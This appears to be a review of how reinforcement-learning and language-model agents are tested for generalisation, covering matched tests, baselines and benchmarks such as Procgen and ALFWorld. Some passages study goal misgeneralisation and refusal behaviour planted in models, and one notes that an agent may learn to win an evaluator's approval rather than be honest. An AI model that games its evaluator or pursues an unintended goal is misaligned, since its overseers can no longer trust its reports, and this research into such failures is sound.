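A test with matched keys cannot distinguish the two methods. A mixed test with 10% grey keys barely distinguishes them, because their difference of 0.05 on grey keys shrinks to 0.005 in the pooled reward. With equal numbers of each colour, PPO's pooled reward is 0.89, so its drop from 0.94 looks about a third as large as the drop on grey keys alone.

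The average over runs also doesn't show how much the runs differ. With familiar keys, the standard deviation between PPO runs was at most 0.005. With grey keys, it was 0.12, compared with 0.03 for IPO, so PPO agents that performed almost identically on the matched test differed widely on the new colour. With ten runs per method, the standard error of the difference between the grey-key averages is about 0.04, so IPO's higher average could be due to chance, though the evidence that IPO is more consistent is stronger.

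The reward does not determine the success rate either. A reward of 0.94 corresponds to reaching the goal in about 17 steps. PPO's 0.80 with grey keys could mean that the agents always reached the goal but needed 56 steps on average, or that they failed in 15% of episodes and took the usual 17 or so steps in the rest.

The result also depends on how the game represents colour. MiniGrid gives the agent numbers instead of a picture, with 0 for red, 1 for green and 5 for grey. Sonar and colleagues chose grey because its number is furthest from those of the training colours. A grey key therefore gives the network a value well outside the training range, and the agent might have handled a colour numbered 2 better. An agent that did not receive the colour number could not tell a room with a grey key from one with a red key.

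In a second experiment, a simulated robot opened doors with a hook. It trained with hinge friction of 0 and 0.1 and was tested at 1.1 to 1.5. As the test friction rose, PPO's success rate fell from 97% to 78% and IPO's from 99% to 81%. In three of five runs, PPO learned to move the door with the outside of the hook, which works when the hinge turns easily but is less reliable when it is stiff. IPO learned to hook the handle in all five. Both techniques could easily have succeeded in a test at the training friction.

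### Small changes to a familiar game

An agent can fail badly even when the level and colours are familiar. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the highest, to play Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player walks along the lines of a grid, scores the first time it covers each line segment, and loses if it touches any of five enemies. The researchers built a copy of the game that they could alter. In one example, they filled in a single segment before the game began. The agent was then slightly closer to completing the level, but its reward fell about tenfold.

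The researchers divide the possible states of a game into three groups. *On-policy* states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy from the usual start. *Off-policy* states are those the agent doesn't reach but some other policy would. *Unreachable* states are valid positions that no policy can reach from the usual start, such as a board with a segment already filled in at the first move. They consider unreachable states the most informative. An agent that stored a value for every state and action could try all the reachable ones during training, and would then do well in on-policy and off-policy states without generalising.

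Witty and colleagues created off-policy states by having a person or another agent play part of the game, or by making a series of random moves, before the trained agent took over. They created unreachable states by removing or shifting enemies, adding a segment, filling in up to four segments, or moving the player's starting position. The agent did worst with filled segments and new starting positions, where it mostly stood still and often lost without covering a single segment. The agent also consistently overestimated the value of unfamiliar states, although its errors in the normal game were small and showed no such bias.

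A change to a game may make it harder as well as unfamiliar. To check this, the researchers trained new agents on each altered version and compared their rewards with the original agent's reward in the normal game. The new agents earned 94% as much with an added segment, 90% with random starting positions, 77% with filled segments and 74% with a shifted enemy. Difficulty therefore explains only a small part of the collapse with filled segments and new starting positions. Agents trained with fewer enemies earned 14%, so the comparison is of little use for that change.

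The likely cause is that the agent's habits limited the states it trained on, as they did for Suau's agent in the corridor. Agents that began each training episode with 50 random moves earned nearly twice the original agent's reward in the altered games and in positions set up by people. Performance on unfamiliar states fell slightly when training continued until the reward stopped rising.

### Training choices behind an apparent advantage

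Two methods may perform differently on unseen cases because of how researchers trained them. Several influential papers reported that policies written as short computer programs perform better on new cases than neural networks. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the benchmarks behind this claim and trained the networks differently.

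In a car-racing simulator, the original networks lapped one training track in 54 seconds, compared with 61 for the programs, but they crashed on both new tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs coped better because they drove more slowly. The reward was β times the car's speed along the track, minus penalties for sideways movement and for straying from the centre. When the researchers lowered β from 1 to 0.5, the networks' average lap time rose to 77 seconds. Of the 13 networks that learned to complete the training track, ten completed one of the new tracks and nine completed the other. All four networks that learned a harder training track completed both of its test tracks.

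These figures leave out the networks that never learned to complete a training lap (17 of 30 on the first track and 11 of 15 on the second). If we count every network, about 30% succeeded on any new track, whereas all three program runs did. The experiment shows that cautious networks can handle new tracks, but not that the training method reliably produces such networks.

In the Karel benchmark of grid puzzles, agents train on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids and are tested on 100 × 100 grids. An earlier network that received the whole grid as input scored a perfect 1.00 on the small versions of two of the five puzzles and 0.00 on the large versions. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network only its own last action and the information available to the programs about the squares next to the agent. It scored 1.00 on both small and large grids in four puzzles. In the fifth, its score fell from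 0.59 on small grids to 0.04 on large ones, and the programs' score fell from 0.45 to zero.

An agent that sees only the neighbouring squares can learn rules, such as following the right-hand wall, that work in a maze of any size. The tester counts the large grid as unseen, but most of what the agent observes in it is familiar. By contrast, the language models in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (2026), which searched for shortest paths, handled unfamiliar maps well but consistently failed when the problems became longer.

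In the third benchmark, a car must leave a parking space. The gap between the neighbouring cars is 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in testing.

| Policy | Training success | Test success | Gap | Solved all 100 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 26% | 16% | 10 points | 2 of 30 |
| Neural networks | 86% | 18% | 68 points | 0 of 15 |

The programs have the smaller gap and the only perfect test results, but the networks have a slightly higher average success rate on the test. An even mixture of training and test spaces would favour the networks by 52% to 21%. Tighter spaces are harder to leave, and the experiment has no agents trained on them, so we can't tell how much of the networks' drop comes from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

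The 2026 version of the work, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, attributes much of the reported advantage of programs to differences in training. It argues that a method can generalise only if the set of policies it can represent includes one that works on new cases and training can find that policy. In the racing and grid benchmarks, the networks could already represent such a policy, and the changes to training helped them find it.

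Rajabpour and colleagues also propose a maze with wide corridors as a task on which programs should have a real advantage. Their automatically written program solved every maze, while a neural network with memory scored 0.09 on mazes of the training size and 0.11 on larger ones. The network has almost no generalisation gap because it never learned the task. The program reads the full map and the location of the goal, although the researchers describe the task as one for an agent that senses only nearby squares. If the network had only that local view, the program had more information than the network, which is the kind of difference they criticise in earlier work.

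### When training on the test game gives a lower score

Witty and colleagues estimated how well an agent could do on each altered game by training agents on it. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found games where this estimate is too low, because agents trained on a different version did better. The title refers to the idea that a tennis player might prepare for windy outdoor matches by learning the basics indoors.

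The researchers built 60 variations of small grid versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout. To make a noisy game, they listed every state, calculated the probability of each move from one state to another, and added random noise to these probabilities, so the game sometimes jumps to a state that the normal rules forbid. They tested two agents in the noisy game, one trained in that game and the other trained in the noise-free game.

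In many of the variations, the agent trained without noise scored higher. The result held for two learning algorithms and two exploration methods, with scores averaged over 500 agents trained for 1,000 episodes each. It also held for a more natural change, in which agents were tested against teleporting ghosts. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts beat those trained against teleporting ones.

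The effect did not appear everywhere. Bono and colleagues recorded which actions each agent had tried in which states. When the two agents had mostly tried the same actions in the same states, the agent trained without noise did at least as well as the other. When their experience differed widely, the agent trained on the test game tended to do better. This correlation is modest and doesn't establish the cause. Most of the experiments used agents that store a separate value for each state and action. It is uncertain how far the effect extends beyond small games, although a supplementary experiment with deep Q-networks gave consistent results.

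The study shows that the score of an agent trained on the test game is not an upper limit for that game, so an agent trained elsewhere that equals this score may still have room to improve. Because the study compares two agents on one test, it does not show that an agent does better on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones.

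## What a matched test can and cannot tell apart

In the key-colour experiment by Sonar and colleagues, agents that performed almost identically with red and green keys differed widely with grey ones. More episodes with red and green keys would not have revealed this difference. A matched test cannot distinguish two policies that act alike on every case it can contain, however many cases are run.

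### Two rules with the same behaviour

Suppose every training room has a red key, a blue key and a red door. One agent learns to use the key that fits the door, and another learns to use the red key. In these rooms, both agents pick up the red key and open the door. In a room with a blue door, the first agent picks up the blue key and opens the door, while the second picks up the red key and fails. The varied feature is the door's colour, so a room with a blue door is an unseen case even though every training room had a blue key.

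A matched test draws its contexts from a set *C*. If policies π₁ and π₂ choose each action with the same probability in every situation that can arise in those contexts, they produce the same episodes with the same probabilities. Then *s*(π₁, *c*) = *s*(π₂, *c*) for every *c* in *C*, so *S*(π₁, *p*) = *S*(π₂, *p*) for every distribution *p* over *C*. Running more episodes reduces the sampling error, but both averages converge to the same value. A different measure, such as the time taken, would not distinguish the policies either, because it would be calculated from episodes that are equally likely under both.

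On a mixed test, the expected pooled scores differ by (1 − *w*)(*u*₁ − *u*₂). If 1% of the rooms have blue doors, the difference is at most one percentage point. A tester who looks at the blue-door rooms separately can learn much more, if the sample contains any. A random sample of 100 rooms has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

Real policies seldom act exactly alike, so a long matched test may show that one agent takes a slightly different route. That difference doesn't reveal which rule the agent uses to choose a key.

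Ordinary training often leaves such questions open. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out cases from the training source. They trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models performed similarly on standard tests but differed on "stress tests" of particular aspects of behaviour. Such differences between almost identical models suggest that training had not settled which rule they would learn. Harder cases or misleading training data could have explained the results if every model's score had dropped by the same amount.

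With agents, the open question may be which goal they pursue. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies the argument to honesty. An agent rewarded when an evaluator approves its answers may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of being honest. If the evaluator made no mistakes in training, both habits earned the same reward.

### What a matched result does establish

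A matched test rules out policies that fail on familiar cases. If the blue key is sometimes nearer than the red one, an agent that always takes the nearest key will fail in some rooms. The test therefore narrows down the policies an agent might be following, but it can't tell the remaining ones apart.

If each kind of case is also as common in the test as it will be in use, the score estimates how often the agent will succeed. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a narrow guarantee that covers new samples from exactly the same distribution. That is enough for an agent used in a building where every door is red and will stay red.

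When the individual test cases are held out of training, a good score also shows that the agent has learned to do more than replay its training episodes. The CoinRun agents trained on only 100 levels scored poorly on held-out levels.

A matched score is also the baseline for measuring a drop. Suppose an agent opens 40% of doors with unfamiliar keys. If it opens 95% with familiar keys, it has a skill that does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. If it opens 45% with familiar keys, it has barely learned the task, and the problem may not be a lack of varied keys in training.

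### Keys and Chests

In 2019, Matthew Barnett suggested a game called Keys and Chests as a way to produce a skilled agent that pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues built a version of it from Procgen's heist game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and one key disappears. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for the keys.

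The training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limits the reward. An agent that collects keys for their own sake earns a high reward there because it comes across plenty of chests while looking for keys. The test mazes have twice as many keys as chests, so the number of chests limits the reward and half of the keys are useless. Langosco and colleagues found that in the test mazes the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. Its average reward was much lower than in the training mazes.

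The keys and chests look the same in both versions, but the ratio of keys to chests in the second is unfamiliar. A tester who considered only appearance would call the second version a matched test.

A low score can't show whether an agent has lost its skill or is using it for the wrong goal. When the door is blue, an agent that turns in circles and an agent that walks to the red key both score zero. Langosco and colleagues call the first a failure of capability and the second *goal misgeneralisation*. In another of their experiments, the coin in CoinRun was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, often missing the coin.

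One proposed formal method uses an agent's path to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a failure of capability. It calculates how probable the path would be for an agent pursuing a goal, averaged over a list of possible goals, and for one following a simple rule that turns observations into actions, averaged over many such rules. If the reward is low but the path is more probable for the goal-directed agent, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a test on paths constructed in a 20 × 20 grid, those that led straight to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for those that mostly wandered at random. The method needs a list of plausible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

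Looking inside the network isn't always a reliable alternative. The CoinRun agent had a critic, a component that estimated future reward during training. Its estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. This suggests that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 episodes in which it got there.

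It is also hard to guess which of two goals an agent will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross and recorded which object each agent reached first in 276 pairs. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the pairs they had set aside.

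Brown and Young also trained many of these agents on one object and then on another. Features of the first object still attracted the agents after the second stage, so two agents with the same final training could choose differently between new objects. Brown and Young could predict many of these choices from the training history, using a simple model of how each feature gains or loses value. Training records can therefore provide information that a matched test on the final goal does not.

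### How often training must separate the goals

In the CoinRun experiment, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many such levels an agent needs. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the intended one, and *distinguishing* otherwise.

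One version of Keys and Chests has two kinds of level. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent needs every key, so collecting them all wastes little or no time. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that collects every key wastes time on seven it can't use. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, so a lower score with 10 keys is not due to a lower maximum.

Rare distinguishing levels may not be enough to correct an agent. Suppose the total reward on each level ranges from 0 to 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal does as well as possible on the other levels, so its average reward is at most α below the best. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with this policy. We can't infer from this how likely that outcome is.

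The proposed remedy is to choose training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the agent's own. An agent that ignores chests has high regret on levels with few chests, so training uses those levels more often. In the ideal case, training would keep the agent's regret below ε on every level, so its average reward on any mixture of levels would be within ε of the best possible average.

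The researchers tested this idea in Keys and Chests and in two games where a mouse looks for cheese. During training, the cheese is usually in the corner in one game and on a dish in the other. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the source of training levels, then tested every agent only on distinguishing levels.

| Training method | Selection of levels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | At random from a fixed mixture | Needed about 10% distinguishing levels in Keys and Chests and the corner game, and about 1% in the dish game |
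| PLR, estimated regret | Replays levels with high regret | Succeeded with 1% in the corner game, but was the least robust regret method overall |
| ACCEL, estimated regret | Replays high-regret levels and edits them to make similar ones | Succeeded with 1% in the corner game, but did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests |
| ACCEL, exact regret | The same, with the best possible reward calculated for each level | Succeeded in all three games at every share tested above zero, down to 0.001% |

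Estimated regret compares the agent's current reward with the highest it has ever earned on that level. In Keys and Chests, an agent seldom earns a high reward by chance when chests are rare, so its best past reward is low. The estimated regret is then low too, even though the agent still has much to learn. The exact version avoids this error but needs a program that can solve every level, which testers won't have for most real tasks.

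An agent can fail on a kind of case that occurred in its training. Agents trained with domain randomisation and 1% distinguishing levels had seen levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, but they still collected too many keys. A matched test with the same 1% share could reveal this failure if the tester scored those levels separately, but the pooled success rate would hide it.

### Training that lowers the score on other cases

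Training on familiar cases can also make an agent worse on unfamiliar ones that require the same skill. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models that behave this way. They put the label A or B in front of the same multiple-choice questions, then trained a small model to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

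The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B. Since the questions were identical, the model hadn't lost the knowledge needed to answer them. It had scored 65% before any of this training, so reinforcement learning had mostly restored an existing ability for one label.

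A larger version had six labels and 20 characters, each of whom answered questions with a different set of three labels. After reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F, accuracy was about 60% on those three and zero on the others. Accuracy would therefore be about 60% on a matched test and about 30% on an even mixture of all six labels. In a third version, the labels were years. Training on questions labelled 2025 and then 2026 raised accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero.

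The researchers also analyse a simplified model of training that relates directly to the two key rules. Suppose an agent follows policy *i* with probability *w*ᵢ = e^(ηᵢ)/Σ e^(ηⱼ), where training adjusts only the numbers η. Let *r*ᵢ be the average reward of policy *i* in training and *R̄* the average over the whole mixture. Following the gradient of *R̄* changes each η at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R̄*).

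Policies that earn less than the best reward gradually disappear. If two policies share the best reward *r*\*, the difference between their η values changes at the rate (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)(*r*\* − *R̄*). This is positive if policy *i* starts out more probable, so its lead grows as long as worse policies remain in the mixture. An agent that starts out slightly favouring "use the red key" may therefore end up favouring it more strongly, even though "use the key that fits" earns the same reward.

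Barzdukas and colleagues stress that their models are artificial and may not resemble failures that arise naturally. They planted the refusals themselves, and none of their characters answered questions with every label. Reinforcement learning therefore had no general policy to select, so the experiment can't show how often it would select a narrow policy over a general one.

### Whether familiar scores predict unfamiliar ones

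A matched test may still be a useful predictor even though it can't settle whether an agent generalises. If agents that do better on familiar cases usually do better on unfamiliar ones too, a tester could often use a matched test to pick the agent that generalises better.

The best evidence for this comes from classifiers. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on data from the training source and on data from elsewhere. After they rescaled the accuracies to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, the results often fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for at least 99.5% of the variation between models (*R*² ≥ 0.995) for new versions of two standard image collections, and 98% for satellite photographs from later years. In one detailed comparison, changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of data moved models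 along the line but not away from it.

This finding is compatible with the indistinguishability argument. Many pairs of rules could agree on familiar cases and disagree elsewhere, but ordinary training may rarely produce such pairs. Models usually did worse on the new data, so the line doesn't mean that accuracy stays the same. To draw such a line, a tester must first measure comparable models on unfamiliar cases. The line is also of little use for agents that tie on the matched test, as those of Sonar and colleagues did.

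Miller and colleagues found exceptions too. In tumour detection from tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) used the same task and retrained the last layer of each of ten networks for between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, longer training raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. When they plotted all the networks on one graph using only the models trained for ten passes, this pattern disappeared, which may explain why earlier studies had missed it. They also found inverse relationships in four of five further datasets. In these datasets, a tester who keeps whichever version scores highest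 on familiar cases would discard the versions that work best on unfamiliar cases.

Performance on familiar cases can be inversely related to performance on unfamiliar ones when a feature helps in training but misleads elsewhere. In the waterbirds dataset, each type of background goes with one class of bird in training and the other class in the test. A model that relies more on the background therefore does better on familiar images and worse on unfamiliar ones. The red key plays the same role if the test consists of blue doors.

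Many benchmarks may show a positive relationship because they do not include such reversals. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) audits leading datasets and concludes that most are unsuitable for testing reliance on misleading features. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the relationship negative.

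Pooling can also hide reversals. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched several benchmarks for groups of unfamiliar examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar examples did worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the unfamiliar examples, even though models with higher familiar accuracy tended to do better over the full set. Such a search could just collect examples that are hard for every model. To guard against this, the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, according to MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

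There is less evidence about agents, and it is mixed. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites and closely reproduces results for robot policies in which reinforcement learning had a higher success rate than imitation on both familiar cases (94% versus 78%) and unfamiliar ones (75% versus 55%). *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reports that language-model agents scored lower on unfamiliar cases, but that broadly the same training methods helped most on both kinds of case.

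Other studies of language-model agents compare the same model before and after training. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* reports that reinforcement learning raised success in the training environment but often lowered it in others. The effect depends on the environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training a model on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, cut its score in a simulated online shop from 28.6 to 10.3. Training the same model to answer questions by searching raised its shop score by 18.5 points.

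*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) compares team rankings on public and hidden tasks in a competition between agents for industrial maintenance. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.69 for 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 for 13 teams in the execution track. With so few teams, the 95% interval for execution runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the true relationship could be strongly negative or moderately positive. The hidden tasks may also have been of a familiar kind. Even in the planning track, scores fell by an average of 11 points on the hidden tasks. The 20 teams in that track had only eight different public scores, so many were tied.

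## Checking scores against scripts, random play and released code

A score on unseen cases still needs a baseline. Opening 60% of doors with grey keys is a strong result if random play opens 2% of them, but a weak one if random play opens 58%. The unseen cases may also be easier than the seen ones, or a short script may solve both.

The simplest routine to compare an agent against is one that does nothing. In τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, the scoring program mainly checks whether the agent has left the company's database in the right state. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that stops immediately passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double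 Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a slightly lower retail figure of 5 out of 115 tasks, or about 4%. An agent that scored 40% on the airline tasks would therefore be only two percentage points ahead of one that does nothing.

Random play can expose faults in the scoring too. *CogArena* (2026), a set of behavioural experiments for AI agents, includes a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. The same code scores the script and the agents. In an early version, random responses passed four checks too easily. The researchers tightened two, dropped one and replaced the other.

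### The seen and unseen games of ALFWorld

ALFWorld is a collection of text games about household chores, such as washing a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. The agent reads a description of what is in front of it and types commands to go somewhere, open a drawer, or take, clean, heat or cool an object. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) provides 3,553 training games and two test sets.

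The 140 *seen* games take place in rooms that occur in training. Their combinations of chore, object, destination and room also occur in training, but the objects are in different places or numbers. The 134 *unseen* games take place in rooms that never occur in training, although the agent may have had to put the same object in the same kind of place before. If the room is the varied feature, the seen games are a matched test made of held-out cases.

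Shridhar and colleagues say the seen games measure in-distribution generalisation and the unseen games measure out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who trained language models to simulate text games, label the same two sets "OOD-Seen" and "OOD-Unseen". The "OOD-Seen" label could lead a reader to mistake a matched result for evidence about unfamiliar rooms.

The unseen games are not always harder. On games that involved cooling an object, one of the first agents for ALFWorld completed 46% of its training games, 50% of the seen test games and 76% of the unseen ones. This version of the agent always chose the most likely words for its commands. ALFWorld also comes with a hand-written expert program, which has access to information that agents don't get. It solves 83.6% of seen games and 90.3% of unseen ones. Since the expert never trained in any room, unfamiliarity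 can't explain the difference. The unseen games may be slightly easier, but the sets are small enough that the 7-point difference could also be chance.

### A script that checks one fact per stop

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a scripted reference called Patrol to find out how little the games require. They counted how often each kind of object lies in each kind of place in the training games. Patrol goes to the most likely places first, opens whatever is closed, and checks only whether the object is there. Once it finds the object, it follows a fixed sequence for that type of chore. If the task is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, Patrol might take ten steps to look in cabinets 6, 5 and 4, find the bowl in cabinet 4, wash it and put it away.

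Patrol can get its one fact from either the description of the scene or the list of commands that the game currently accepts. Many trained agents receive this list at every step. The command "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is on the list only when the bowl is in that cabinet, so a policy can locate the bowl from the list alone.

The trained agent in the comparison, GiGPO-7B, is a language model with seven billion parameters. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced its training method, which runs eight attempts at each task and favours the more successful ones. The method also compares the agent's actions when several attempts reach the same situation. The published success rate is 90.8%, averaged over three training runs. The model's public download page, *GiGPO-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-ALFWorld*, shows that its training prompt included the list of accepted commands.

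The figure for random play comes from *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), and the rest from Chen and Chen.

| Policy | Seen games | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the accepted commands | not given | 0.7% (1 of 134) |
| Built-in expert | 83.6% | 90.3% |
| Patrol, reading the description | 98.6% (138 of 140) | 100% (134 of 134) |
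| Patrol, reading only the command list | 97.1% | 100% |
| GiGPO-7B | 97.1% | 91.8% |

Patrol's two failures with the description occurred in unusual layouts. In one, a ladle lay on a dining table that the script would have reached only after 27 cabinets. In the other, a desk shared its location with a drawer, and the script never managed to inspect it.

The unseen games have new rooms, but objects are kept in the same kinds of places as in the training games. Bowls, for example, are still mostly in cabinets. Frequencies from the training games therefore remain a good guide, much as local rules did in the large Karel grids. GiGPO-7B's score of 91.8% shows that it can work in rooms with new layouts, but not that it observes its surroundings closely, because the games don't require that.

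The table also shows that a low random score is not enough to establish that the games demand much skill. Random play solves almost none of them, but a routine with one observation per stop solves them all. The random score also depends on the available actions. An agent that picks at random from a list of valid commands always produces a valid command. Shridhar and colleagues calculated that an agent combining ten words or word fragments at random would have about a 7 in 10⁴⁴ chance of producing one.

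A low score from one script is weak evidence that simple scripts can't solve a benchmark. Yang and colleagues tried a script that picks the command sharing the most words with the task, and even let it preview what each command would do. It solved 18 of the 134 unseen games. Anyone who had tried only this one would have concluded that ALFWorld was hard for simple scripts.

### Changing what the agent reads

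Patrol's success shows that a routine could solve the games, not that trained agents follow one. To investigate the agents themselves, Chen and Chen changed the games in ways that would defeat particular routines:

| Test | Change | GiGPO-7B, seen | GiGPO-7B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 97.1% | 91.8% |
| Emptied observations | The agent gets the command list but no descriptions | 78.6% | 74.6% |
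| Decoy actions | The list offers to take the target object at every stop, whether or not it is there | 89.3% | 83.6% |
| Both of these | No descriptions and a misleading list | 35.0% | 23.9% |
| Silent failures | Each handling of an object fails with a 30% chance | 93.6% | 87.3% |
| True hint | The task names a place that holds the object | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| False hint | The task names a place that does not hold it | 71.4% | 64.9% |

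On unseen games, emptying the observations lowers the score by 17 points and adding decoys lowers it by 8. Doing both lowers it by 68 points, compared with about 25 if the two effects simply added up. The agent can largely replace either source of information with the other, so removing only one understates how much the agent uses it. At the extremes, decoys leave the version of Patrol that reads descriptions at 100% and reduce the version that reads the list to 18.7%.

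A second experiment examined single decisions. The researchers took 1,376 situations from games that the expert had solved and edited the description, the list or both so that the correct next action changed. They might, for example, add a bowl to a cabinet where there had been none. If *A* is the action whose correctness changes, the agent's responsiveness is

*R* = σ × [π(*A* | edited input) − π(*A* | original input)],

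where π is the probability that the agent chooses *A*, and σ is +1 if the edit makes *A* correct and −1 if it makes *A* wrong. An agent that fully follows the edit has a responsiveness of 1, and one that ignores it has 0. GiGPO-7B averaged 0.50 for edits to the description and 0.25 for edits to the list. A smaller model with the same type of training showed the opposite pattern, with 0.24 and 0.44. The success rates of these models, 91.8% and 79.1% on unseen games, give no hint that they rely on different information.

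The silent failures test whether an agent notices the results of its actions. When an action fails, nothing in the room changes and the game prints only "Nothing happens." If a chore involves taking, washing and placing an object, and each step has a 0.7 chance of success, the chance of completing all three without a failure is 0.7³ = 34%. Patrol, which does not use this message, solves 33.6% of the unseen games. With an added rule to repeat any action that produces the message, it solves all of them again.

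GiGPO-7B does much better than the basic script, but not because it checks the reply. It immediately repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It usually recovered later, when the next action it tried to take was unavailable, and this delay added about seven steps per game. The same delay would do more harm in a game with a tighter step limit.

When given a false hint, the agent went to the named place first in every unseen game. This was sensible, since the agent had no reason to distrust its instructions, and one wasted trip uses few of the 50 steps allowed. The 27-point loss suggests that the agent often failed to resume an effective search after finding nothing there.

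In every test with a harmful change, losses on seen and unseen games were within six points of each other. Comparing familiar with unfamiliar rooms would not have revealed these weaknesses, because the room was not the feature that mattered.

Chen and Chen point out that decoys and silent failures may never have occurred in the agents' training, so an agent may fail because the event is new to it rather than because it cannot use the descriptions or the replies. They propose next training an agent on the altered games, as Witty and colleagues did in Amidar. Chen and Chen also ran each agent only once per game.

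No trained agent solved any games when the list was removed altogether, which seems a more direct test of whether an agent depends on it. One trivial reason is that the list had also supplied the spelling. Without it, GiGPO-7B typed "coffee table 1" where the game accepts only "coffeetable 1". Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, found a less extreme effect in another model, which had been trained to predict what the game would display next. It completed 37.3% of ALFWorld attempts with the list and 9.0% without it, and the share of steps on which it failed to carry out any action rose from 19% to 65%. Two ALFWorld scores are therefore hard to compare unless both agents received the list or neither did.

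### Random play in Procgen

A random-play baseline is more informative in games where random movement sometimes succeeds. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained six agents for each of eight Procgen games, using two network designs with three random seeds each. The agents trained on 200 levels of their game and were tested on 100 held-out levels from the same generator, so this is a matched test. An agent choosing uniformly at random among the 15 possible actions played the same levels.

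In Heist, a game of coloured keys and locks, an agent scores 10 for reaching the gem and 0 otherwise. On held-out levels, the trained agents averaged 2.88 and random play averaged 3.15, which means they completed about 29% and 32% of levels. The 95% interval for the difference in score (trained minus random) runs from −0.86 to 0.31. The trained agents were therefore indistinguishable from random play, although a small difference either way is possible. Without the random-play score, a reader might take 29% for a modest ability to handle new levels.

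The floor also changes what the generalisation gap means. In the "likeliest action" rows, the same agents always take the action their policy gives the highest probability, instead of sampling an action from those probabilities.

| Heist | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
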